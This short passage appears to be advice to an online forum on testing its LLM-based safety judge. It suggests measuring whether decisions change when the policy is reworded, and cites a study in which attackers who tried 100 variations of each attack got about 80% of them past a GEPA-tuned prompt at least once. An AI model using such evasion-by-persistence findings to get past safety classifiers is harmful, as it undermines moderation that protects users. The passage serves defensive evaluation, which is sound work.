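*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proposes a "Judge Card" for reporting how reliable a model's safety decisions are. The forum could add a similar measure to its report by rewording its policy without changing the meaning, running both versions on the development set, and giving the share of decisions that changed.

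The statement also assumes that people don't keep rewriting a post until it gets through. Jawad and colleagues tested that kind of persistence with 30 attacks. A prompt tuned by the optimizer GEPA missed 33% of attacks in the ordinary test, but when the attacker could try 100 variations of each attack, about 80% of the attacks got through at least once. A forum that expects its users to be that persistent should run a similar test and report the result separately.
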